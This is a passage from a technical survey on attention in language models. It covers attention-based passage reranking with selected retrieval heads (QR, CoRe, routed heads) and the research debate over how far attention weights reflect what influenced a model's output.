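and ranks the passages by the sum of m_h(d) over all heads. Dividing by the number of heads would not change the order, so this is mean pooling.

Long passages have an advantage because the score adds up the attention to every token in a passage. ICR reduces this advantage by running the model again with "N/A" as the query and subtracting the resulting scores from the original ones. This takes two forward passes regardless of the number of passages, while methods that have the model write out a ranking need at least one forward pass per passage.

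The correction removes only part of the length bias. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results on over 4,000 cases in which the longest irrelevant passage was at least five times as long as the relevant one. With all the heads of Mistral 7B, the relevant passage scored higher than the long one in 27% of cases before the correction and 57% after it. With eight selected heads, it scored higher in 56% of cases before and 72% after. Selecting heads alone removed about as much of the length bias as the correction alone did.

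### Heads that attend to the right passage

In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues proposed that a few heads do most of the retrieving, and called them "retrieval heads". They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model generated that token, the head's largest attention weight fell on the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens that it copies.

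Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that this misses heads that find relevant text without copying it, for example when the model paraphrases. They score each head by its average m_h(d) for the correct passage, over a set of questions where that passage is known, and call the highest-scoring heads QR heads. They found these heads with as few as 70 questions.

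Each selected set in the comparison had 16 heads. The ranking scores are nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of search tasks from many fields. nDCG@10 gives credit for relevant passages in the top ten, with more credit for higher positions. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 100 when it ranks first, 63 when second, 50 when third, and 0 when below tenth.

| Heads used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
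| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 22.6 |
| Original retrieval heads | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| QR heads found on the needle test | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| QR heads found on real search questions | 47.5 | 31.9 |

The fourth row separates the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the data. On Llama, changing the rule while keeping the needle test raised the result by 3.4 points, and switching to real questions added only 0.7. The pattern is the same on Qwen.

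### Heads that separate right from wrong passages

A head can give the correct passage a lot of attention and a wrong one even more. Tran and colleagues therefore score heads by contrast:

S(h) = exp(m_h(d⁺)/τ) / (exp(m_h(d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(m_h(d⁻)/τ)), with the sum over the wrong passages d⁻

Here d⁺ is the correct passage, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the score responds to small differences. The heads with the highest average score are called CoRe (contrastive retrieval) heads.

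Suppose one head gives attention scores of 0.20 to the correct passage and 0.25 to a single wrong one, while another gives 0.10 to the correct passage and 0.02 to the wrong one. The QR rule ranks the first head higher. With τ = 0.1, the heads' contrastive scores are 0.38 and 0.69, so CoRe ranks the second higher. With τ = 0.001, the value chosen for Mistral, the contrastive scores are practically 0 and 1, so CoRe measures little more than how often the correct passage scores highest.

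To find the heads, Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions, each with one correct passage and 49 wrong ones that a search system had rated as similar to the question. They kept the top eight heads and also used eight for the QR rule. The table gives average nDCG@10 over 15 BEIR datasets after reordering the first 40 search results.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Granite 3.2 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
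| Order left unchanged | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| All heads (ICR) | 47.9 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| QR heads | 48.9 | 51.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| CoRe heads | 50.9 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 51.0 |

CoRe heads give the best results for every model, but their gain over the original search results (top row) can be small. On Mistral, reordering by CoRe heads improved the results by 1.8 points, while reordering by all heads or by QR heads made them worse.

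The weakness of the QR rule is clearest on Quora, where the task is to find a question that duplicates a given one among many similar questions. On Mistral, all heads scored 81.1, QR heads 71.5 and CoRe heads 85.2. QR heads also did worse than all heads on the other three models. A head that attends to anything on the same topic gets a high QR score but can't pick out the duplicate. The original search order scored 86.7, higher than even the CoRe heads. The prompt may be part of the reason, because its instruction was to find information relevant to the query, which is a poor description of a duplicate. Tran and colleagues report that CoRe heads beat the original order when the prompts are written for such tasks.

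The form of the contrast also matters. Dividing the attention on the correct passage by the attention on wrong ones worked on Mistral, with an average of 50.6, but averaged only 18.0 on Qwen3 4B. A head that gives almost no attention to the wrong passages can have a huge ratio even if it gives very little to the correct one.

On Natural Questions, one of the BEIR datasets, accuracy peaked with nine CoRe heads on Mistral and four on Llama, and adding more heads often lowered it. CoRe heads lie mostly in the middle layers, and removing the last half of the layers hardly changed the rankings. For Llama, this follows from the heads' positions, because its eight CoRe heads are all in layers 8 to 14 of 32 and later layers cannot affect the attention maps of earlier ones.

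### What the label "retrieval head" covers

Tran and colleagues list the eight highest-scoring heads under each of three methods meant to find the heads that retrieve information from the context. On Llama 3.1 8B, the CoRe list shares no heads with the needle-test list and three with the QR list. On Mistral, it shares two with each, and only head 0 in layer 18 is on all three lists.

The needle test uses the attention map's rows for the answer, where the model is already copying text, while QR and CoRe use the rows for the question, before the model has written anything. A head could locate the passage while the model processes the question and play no part in copying from it later, or the reverse. The remaining difference between QR and CoRe is whether wrong passages count against a head.

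Longer lists agree much better. Among the top 32 heads on Llama, CoRe shares 16 with the needle test and 27 with QR, while two random sets of 32 from 1,024 heads would share one on average. A few dozen heads may be involved in retrieval in some way, with each rule ranking different ones highest. However, heads further down the list have much lower scores, and Tran and colleagues regard them as unimportant for retrieval. Zhang and colleagues found less agreement between QR heads and the original retrieval heads of the same model, which shared 8 of the top 32.

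The needle-test heads are mediocre rankers. On Llama they averaged 50.0 on BEIR, slightly below the 50.2 of all heads together. They are also not the most important heads for the needle test. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the top 32 QR heads, Llama failed the test almost completely, but disabling the top 32 original retrieval heads did much less damage. The description "retrieval head" is therefore incomplete without the scoring rule, the data and the cut-off used to select the heads.

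Head scores also depend on what the model has to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, hid a six-digit number in a video, either spoken or shown on screen. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the number, minus its attention from an uninformative question to the number. Across eight models, 69% to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for spoken and on-screen numbers. The scores matched less closely when the model had to find a natural image instead of digits.

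Disabling the top 5% of heads in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cut accuracy on the spoken version from 98.3% to zero. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 96.9%. This control shows that the selected heads matter more than others in their layers, which attention scores alone could not show.

The same study casts doubt on whether these heads do only retrieval. In that model, 14 heads ranked in the top 20 for both speech and screen. The model initially scored 72.5 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and disabling these heads lowered the score by 22.3 points more than disabling random heads did. Solving these problems may require finding details in the picture, which would still be retrieval. Or the heads may also do something else, and "retrieval" describes only the task researchers used to find them.

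### Choosing heads for each query

All these methods find one set of heads and use it for every query. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* that the best heads vary by query. They tested the fixed sets on BEIR and on BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching a query to a passage takes reasoning. BRIGHT's queries include programming and mathematics problems.

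| nDCG@10 | All heads | QR heads | CoRe heads | Heads chosen per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEIR, Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 43.0 |
| BEIR, Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| BEIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| BEIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| BRIGHT, Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| BRIGHT, Llama 3.2 3B | 15.5 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
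| BRIGHT, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| BRIGHT, Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0 | 14.8 | 15.9 | 16.5 |

In Tian and colleagues' comparison, with all four models, QR heads beat CoRe heads on BEIR but lost to them on BRIGHT. The BEIR result contradicts that of Tran and colleagues, who developed CoRe, and the reason is unclear. Tian and colleagues reordered 200 results from a keyword search, while Tran and colleagues reordered 40 from a neural one. But CoRe heads also won when Tran and colleagues used keyword search and when they reordered 100 results. The evidence so far does not show that either rule for choosing heads is better in general.

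To choose heads for each query, Tian and colleagues first keep the 64 heads that individually rank passages best. For each training query, a search adds one head at a time, up to eight, as long as the ranking improves, and then tries swapping heads. A small network, the router, learns to predict the chosen heads from the query alone, so it can select heads for a new query without being given the correct passages.

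The router beats the better fixed set in every row, but only by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Because it does well on both benchmarks, a user doesn't have to know in advance which fixed set suits the task. It does slightly worse than CoRe heads on many of the programming and mathematics queries, perhaps because it was trained on ordinary web searches.

The router's training labels are noisy, so the small gains don't show that queries need only slightly different heads. If a query has one relevant passage, every set of heads that ranks it first gets a perfect score. The search stops at the first such set it finds, and many others may have been equally good.

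The choice of heads also depends on which tokens' attention is measured. *RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) has a model write out its reasoning about the question and the passages, then measures attention from that reasoning instead of from the question. It keeps just two heads per model, chosen by their attention to relevant passages, and then trains the model so that these heads' attention ranks passages well. With a model of 4 billion parameters, this beat the strongest rival, a trained ranker that uses QR heads, by 3.1 points on average over nine benchmarks. Because of the training, the result is weak evidence of how the original model used the two heads.

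### Useful heads and understood heads

AT2 compares each head's attention with what changes the model's output. The ranking methods instead compare it with human judgements of which passage is relevant, using attention from before the model generates an answer. A CoRe head that reliably picks out the relevant passage is therefore useful for search even if that passage doesn't affect the model's answer.

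Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, chose a head by its causal effect and then by its attention. They built questions with a context that contradicts what the model has learned, such as one placing the Space Needle in New York. They then copied the activity of single components from a run on a corrupted prompt into the normal run to see which ones lowered the probability of the answer. About ten heads accounted for most of the effect when the model answered from the context. From these they picked one whose attention was concentrated on the answer, and used it to identify the source of each answer. This worked better than using gradients or asking the model for its source.

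In a second set of questions, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the context with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model answered from memory. The head still attended strongly to the replacement. Its attention map looked much the same whether or not the model used the context, so a reader could not tell from the map alone which had happened. When the researchers raised the attention to the replacement in the layers that matter most for using the context, the model answered from the context in 92% of these cases.

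AT2's coefficients also need careful interpretation, even though they come from ablations. If two heads always attend to the same tokens, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, so one coefficient can end up near zero even though both heads do the same thing. A head whose attention weights are small but informative may need a large coefficient to affect the prediction. Because the ablations remove parts of the prompt rather than heads, a large coefficient means that a head's attention helps predict influence, but that influence may pass through other heads that attend to the same words.

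Zhang and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why their heads work. Because their score uses only attention weights, a head that copies a name from the passage and one that suppresses that name could both qualify.

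## How well attention weights show what influenced the output

A token can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence on the output. For example, the head that Basu and colleagues picked attended to the same part of the context whether the model took its answer from there or from memory. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how often attention and influence differ like this, first in small text classifiers and later in large language models.

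### How weight and influence come apart

The size of an attention weight alone doesn't show how much it affected the output, because the effect also depends on the value vector the weight multiplies and on how the rest of the model uses the result.

The head's contribution from token s to the residual stream at position t is A[t,s] W_O v[s]. In 2020 Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of that vector instead of the weight alone:

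norm-weighted score[t,s] = A[t,s] × ‖W_O v[s]‖

The double bars stand for length. A typical attention sink has a large weight and a short value vector, so its score is small. But the score doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the probability of the answer, because a length has no sign.

Heads in a layer add their outputs together, so they can cancel. If one head writes a vector from "France" and another writes its exact opposite, both attention maps show a high weight on "France", but the two heads together contribute nothing. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared the combined effect of each layer's heads in four trained models with the effect the same heads would have if they wrote at right angles to one another. The combined effect was 3% to 17% smaller, so heads in the same layer rarely cancel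 on a large scale. These figures are averages, so heads may still cancel for a few token pairs. The comparison also doesn't cover a head that erases what an earlier layer wrote.

Some influence bypasses attention because the residual stream carries each position's own token towards the output. Maiorca and colleagues measured how sensitive each prediction is to small changes in every input token. The token at the prediction's own position accounted for a median of 22% to 48% of the total sensitivity across positions, depending on the model. Part of this influence passes through the token's attention to itself, but the rest would remain even if the diagonal of every attention map were zero.

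For a head to influence the output, later layers also have to use what it writes. A head in layer 10 can write a long vector in a direction that no later matrix reads, and its attention map and norm-weighted scores would look the same as if the vector were used.

The column labels on an attention map are another problem, because a position in a deep layer also holds information from other tokens. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced the residual stream and found that by the middle layers a position's vector had lost much of its similarity to the token's original embedding. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. They give no figures for either result. If the second result holds up, a map that seems to follow grammar is weak evidence that the model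 is relating those particular words.

### When the most attended token contributes least

Suppose a model has read "The capital of France is", and one head at the last position divides its attention among three tokens. The residual stream has two dimensions, and the first is the final score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". All the numbers are invented.

| | The | capital | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
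| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| W_O v for the token | (0.06, 0.08) | (−1.2, 1.6) | (4, 3) |
| Length of that vector | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Norm-weighted score | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contribution to the lead of "Paris" | 0.04 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Change in the lead if the head cannot attend to the token | +0.33 | +0.35 | −0.42 |

"The" has seven times the attention weight of "France" but contributes a tenth as much to the lead of "Paris". The norm-weighted score ranks the tokens correctly by the size of their contributions, but it doesn't show that "capital" reduces that lead.

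In the last row, the head can no longer attend to "The", so the softmax redistributes its 0.70 to the other two tokens in proportion to their weights, which become 0.67 for "capital" and 0.33 for "France". This raises the lead of "Paris" from 0.20 to 0.53. Removing "The" has nearly as much effect as removing one of the others, even though it contributed almost nothing, because its weight moves to the remaining tokens. This is the same w (v − u) as in the cache experiments, where a deleted token's effect depends on how it differs from the average of the rest. A low norm-weighted score and a large effect under ablation can therefore both be correct for the same sink.

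### "Attention is not Explanation"

The dispute began with classifiers built on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector at each word. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions and joins the two vectors for each word. In these classifiers, a single attention layer uses one set of weights per text to average the vectors, and a final layer turns that average directly into a prediction.

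Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

The first test compared the ranking of input words by attention weight with their rankings by two other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word. The test measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half.

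The table gives the average τ for some of their tasks. For tasks with two classes, the figures are for the first class. The averaging model in the last column has no LSTM, so the vector at each position depends only on the word at that position.

| Agreement with attention (τ) | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
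| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

With the LSTM, attention agreed only weakly with either gradients or leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed better with each other, by more than 0.2 on average, which weakens the objection that all such measures are too noisy to agree with anything.

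The last column matters most for Transformers. In the averaging model, deleting a word removes exactly the information that the attention layer receives from that position. In the LSTM, the vector at each position also contains information about neighbouring words. This mixing probably explains much of the difference, since the attention layer works the same way in both models.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, shuffling changed the model's output by a median of 0.006. The original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with either set. They argued that if both sets of weights yield the same prediction, neither highlighted word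 can be called the reason for it.

Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested text classifiers in the same year by setting attention weights to zero and checking whether the decision changed. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but ranking the weights by their gradients predicted the effects better than ranking them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy and unreliable indicator of importance.

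### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, which did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation need not be the only possible one. A two-class classifier reduces a review of 179 words to a single number, so unsurprisingly many weightings give the same result.

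They then tested whether the classifiers needed learned attention by training versions that always spread attention evenly. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. On two news datasets, the versions with even attention scored 0.960 and 0.934, compared with 0.964 and 0.942 for learned attention. Finding misleading weights in those models is weak evidence about attention, because the models hardly depend on it. On the diabetes records, spreading attention evenly lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

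Another check was to retrain the same model from eight random starting points. The attention weights stayed similar between runs on the film review sentences, but varied a lot on the diabetes records without the diagnosis. This variation makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on the diabetes records less striking.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to make nearly the same predictions as the original while attending differently. The models could do this, but their attention differed less from the original than the attention found in the earlier search. To test whether the new weights were as good as the old, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set to a simple network that processes each word separately and can combine words only with the weights it receives.

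| F1 of the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with the ones it learned itself, so the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. The alternative weights were much worse than the original ones on three of the four datasets. They were just as good on the anaemia records, so the case for treating the original weights as the explanation is weak there.

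This test shows only that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, not that those words produced the LSTM's prediction on a particular text.

### Different weights, same head output

The argument about alternative weights holds exactly for Transformers, because different attention weights can produce the same head output. For example, if three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3, then attention weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all give a weighted sum of 2, so nobody could tell from the head output alone which weights the head had used.

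Keeping the weighted sum unchanged imposes one condition for each number in a value vector, and keeping the row total at 1 imposes one more. With value vectors of length 128 and 1,000 visible tokens, that makes 129 conditions on 1,000 weights. The weights can therefore change in at least 871 independent directions without changing the head output, and small steps in these directions keep all the weights positive. Gino Brunner and colleagues established this for Transformers in 2020, and researchers call such attention weights "not identifiable".

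As Maiorca and colleagues note, the non-identifiability result treats the attention matrix as a free parameter. A real head is more constrained because its query at position t, a vector of perhaps 128 numbers, determines the scores of all 1,000 tokens at once. With the keys fixed, no query can produce most of the alternative rows. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Non-identifiability still means that two maps that look very different may have the same effect, but it does not show that the weights a head actually used were irrelevant.

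### What carries over to causal models

The figures from 2019 describe classifiers with one attention layer. In a decoder-only model, each head produces a full attention map rather than a single row of weights, and most heads are many layers away from the output, so we have no reason to expect a τ of about 0.4 there.

From the second layer on, a causal Transformer resembles the LSTM more than the averaging model, because its vectors already hold information from other positions. The mask keeps information about later tokens out of the vector at position s, so a bright column can reflect tokens before the one in its label but not after it.

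The finding that alternative weights are easy to find probably applies less well to causal Transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights was much less likely to leave the prediction unchanged on the questions about CNN articles, where the model chooses among many possible answers. Next-token prediction is more like that task than like sorting reviews into two classes. But if an experimenter alters only one head in a causal model, the other heads may make up for the change.

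### Summed attention and the Jacobian

Maiorca and colleagues supply the strongest recent evidence in favour of attention, and it concerns totals over many heads and positions. For each input token s and head h, they average the norm-weighted score over the n positions of the text:

m_h(s) = (1/n) Σ A_h[t,s] ‖W_O v[s]‖, with the sum over all positions t

Adding this up over all the heads and dividing by the total gives each token's share of the model's attention, called the per-token marginal attention.

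They computed the shares for 850 documents in 67 open models from 38 families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 117 billion parameters. Because the models use different tokenizers, they spread each token's value over its characters. They also removed the average effect of position, so that the results would not correlate merely because the first token had a high value in every model. The rank correlation between one model's values and the average of the others was 0.87. It fell to 0.02 when they used the others' average for a different document.

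Adding up over tokens instead gives each head's share of the total, a profile that depends mostly on the model rather than the text. Within a model, the profile for one document correlated at 0.95 with the average profile for the other documents. When heads were compared by depth between models with different architectures, the correlation was only 0.37.

Agreement between models does not show that attention tracks influence, since the attention weights in all 67 could be misleading in the same way. To test for influence, Maiorca and colleagues used the Jacobian, the table of a function's derivatives. Take a function with two inputs, a and b, and two outputs, 3a + b and ab. At a = 2 and b = 5, a tiny increase in a raises the first output by 3 times that amount and the second by 5 times. For b, the figures are 1 and 2. These four numbers make up the Jacobian at that point. To get one figure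 per input, one can take the square root of the sum of the squares of its two numbers, which is 5.8 for a and 2.2 for b, so the outputs are more sensitive to a.

A language model's inputs are the numbers in the token embeddings, and its outputs are the scores for every vocabulary word at every position. For each pair of positions s and t, Maiorca and colleagues estimated the size of the block of derivatives of the scores at t with respect to the embedding of input token s. They summed these sizes over all t to get each token's share of the total sensitivity.

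In Qwen2.5-0.5B, these shares had an average rank correlation with the marginal attention of 0.635 over 85 documents, or 0.534 without the norm weighting. Squaring these figures, attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in ranks with the norm weighting and 29% without it. The weighting is clearly worthwhile, but it still leaves more than half the variation unexplained.

The match is easiest to explain in a single layer with its attention weights held fixed. A head's block of the Jacobian is then A[t,s] W_O W_V, so its size is proportional to the attention weight. The norm-weighted sum adds the sizes of the heads' separate effects, while the size of the Jacobian reflects their combined effect, so the two agree if the heads' effects do not cancel much. In a deep model, the sum leaves out indirect paths through intermediate tokens.

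The result is about averages over output positions, and there is no equivalent result for a single output token. A text with two input tokens and two later positions can show that this difference matters.

| | Attention to A | Attention to B | Influence of A | Influence of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First output position | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second output position | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
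| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages match perfectly, although the wrong token gets the largest attention weight at both positions. Someone who asks why a model wrote "Paris" is reading one row of the attention matrix, and matching averages don't show whether that row is right. The Jacobian measure also covers the scores of all possible next tokens, so a token can rank highly because it affects the scores of words other than "Paris". It measures the effect of tiny changes to a token's embedding, which may not predict what happens when the token is missing.

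Maiorca and colleagues also computed the sensitivity shares of four Mamba models, which have no attention, and compared them with the average attention profile of the 67 models. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, not far below the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some tokens seem to matter to any competent predictor of a text. Properties of the words alone, especially their grammatical roles, predicted the shared profile with a correlation of 0.52. Summed attention can therefore match influence fairly well just by picking out generally informative tokens, without reflecting how a particular model reached its output.

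### Tests on single answers

To judge attention on individual answers, researchers need cases where they know the source of the answer. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built such cases from false statements. For example, one passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory.

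The experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and compared four ways of scoring the tokens. Feature ablation replaces each token with a padding token and records the change in the answer's score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. The other two methods display the attention weights of a single head. ATTN uses the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer, and MechLight searches all layers for the head that most favours the answer over its rival.

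The researchers then measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduce uncertainty about where the answer came from. In the tests with one false passage, feature ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight about 17%, and ATTN and integrated gradients about 9% each. With two competing passages, MechLight was best at identifying which one the model had used, removing about 25% of the uncertainty, compared with 18% for feature ablation.

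ATTN and MechLight both show plain attention weights, so the large gap between them comes from the choice of head. Even the better one left at least three quarters of the uncertainty unresolved. MechLight also requires the rival answer in advance, which an ordinary prompt does not supply. With long passages, both attention methods tended to favour the earlier passage, whichever the model had used, while feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases.

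Averages over heads have done no better at distinguishing outcomes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. At the point where the model used or avoided the word, attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of intervention inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. That comparison used 36 matched cases and the heads of one layer, so it would have missed a difference in a few heads in other layers.

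### Raising the attention to function words

The studies so far mostly observed attention, whereas Dangal and Shakya changed it. Function words and punctuation, such as "of", "the" and commas, might help a model carry information across a clause. If attention to these tokens matters, increasing it should help. They added a constant δ to the score of every such token before the softmax, in every head and layer, and tried values of δ up to 2.

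With δ = 2, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B, but performance improved little. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained about 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost about 0.3 at 40 to 90. Llama 3.2 3B's performance fell by up to 5 points.

Dangal and Shakya list several limitations. They ran the Llama models with only two random seeds and call their evidence of harm to the 3B model preliminary. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so attention may not have risen at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and they applied the same bias to every head.

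The measured rise is also surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a group of tokens with half of a row's weight should go from 0.50 to 0.88. The measured rise may be smaller because it included all tokens five positions back, not only function tokens. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is the same as its average for all tokens at that distance. If so, the intervention increased attention to function tokens by much more than 16% to 24%, and it may have disrupted heads that work by attending to other tokens. The experiment shows that increasing attention to function words everywhere does not help. Testing whether the model uses the attention it already gives them would require reducing that attention.

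A second experiment placed four invented facts in a text and checked whether the model ranked the right name above the three wrong ones. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. Attention falls more steeply with distance in Llama, so OPT should do better if that decline determines retrieval. Dangal and Shakya say the opposite, and take the result as their best evidence that the decline does not determine retrieval. Comparing distances within each model supports their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its attention fell. That comparison is also imperfect, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

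Dangal and Shakya got their most interesting positive result by inserting commas where a clause boundary might fall, with random words inserted at random places as a control. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, and the random words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a new comma gives the model another position at which to compute, while extra attention to an existing comma only draws more on what is already there. The commas and random words differed in both placement and kind, so the comparison can't separate the effects of placement and kind.

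### Predicting errors from attention patterns

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) show in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* that attention maps can, to a degree, be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the maps have some connection with the output. They gave three StarCoder2 models (3 to 15 billion parameters) Java code with a missing piece and collected the maps of all heads on inputs of 256 tokens.

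To process so many maps, the researchers treated each one as a picture. They took logarithms of the attention weights so that a few tokens with very high weights did not dominate, then trained an image model, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden patches of the maps. AP-MAE turned each map into a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering program sorted each head's maps into recurring types. A classifier built from decision trees then predicted whether the language model's completion was correct, using only the type of map each head had produced.

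Half of the completions were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program did only slightly better than guessing for variable names, true-or-false values and text strings, where it was right in 55% to 60% of cases. For line endings with the largest model, it was right in just over 70%.

An attention pattern can predict an error without causing it. Suppose long lists of arguments in the code lead both to more errors and to a striped attention map in one head. The stripes would predict errors even if that head's output matrix were zero, so that the head had no effect on anything. Katzy and colleagues say that their method identifies patterns and does not provide explanations.

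They also tested the heads' influence by removing them. For each task, they ranked the heads by how strongly their patterns pushed the prediction program towards "correct" or "incorrect". They then set the outputs of the highest- or lowest-ranked heads to zero on 1,000 completions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. For line endings, removing a few heads from either end of the ranking increased the number of correct completions, with a best net gain of 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points. Removing several hundred made every completion wrong.

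The gains at both ends of the ranking are hard to explain if patterns associated with correct answers mark the heads that produce them, because removing those heads should then do harm from the start. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several groups of heads compete to produce the answer and that removing a few settles the competition, but they say this needs more research. The size of the gain also depends on the equal mix of right and wrong completions, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose.

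### Gradient and relevance methods

Any head's attention map is the same for every candidate next token, so a reader has to use the same row to explain both the score of "Paris" and the score of "Rome". Gradient and relevance methods work backwards from a particular output, so they can give different results for the two tokens.

The simplest combination multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the chosen score changes as the weight changes. In the three-token example, the gradients for the lead of "Paris" are 0.06, −1.2 and 4, and the products are the contributions in the table: 0.04, −0.24 and 0.40. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) uses a version that sets negative gradients to zero, then averages the products over all heads and layers. In the example, this would give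 "capital" a score of 0 and hide its effect against "Paris". They developed the method for encoder models, whose prediction comes from a special classification token.

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so when two sentences both state the answer, it can be close to zero for each of them. Integrated gradients is meant to avoid this by averaging gradients over inputs between a blank text and the real one, but the result depends on the choice of blank text, and the intermediate inputs are unlike any text the model has seen. These problems may partly explain why integrated gradients did so poorly in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

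Relevance propagation divides the score of one output among the parts of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the input tokens, keeping the total the same at every step. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes how the version by Chefer, Gur and Wolf handles an image classifier. In a photograph with two dogs, this version highlights the dog that matches the chosen class, while rollout, which cannot depend on the class, also highlights unrelated regions.

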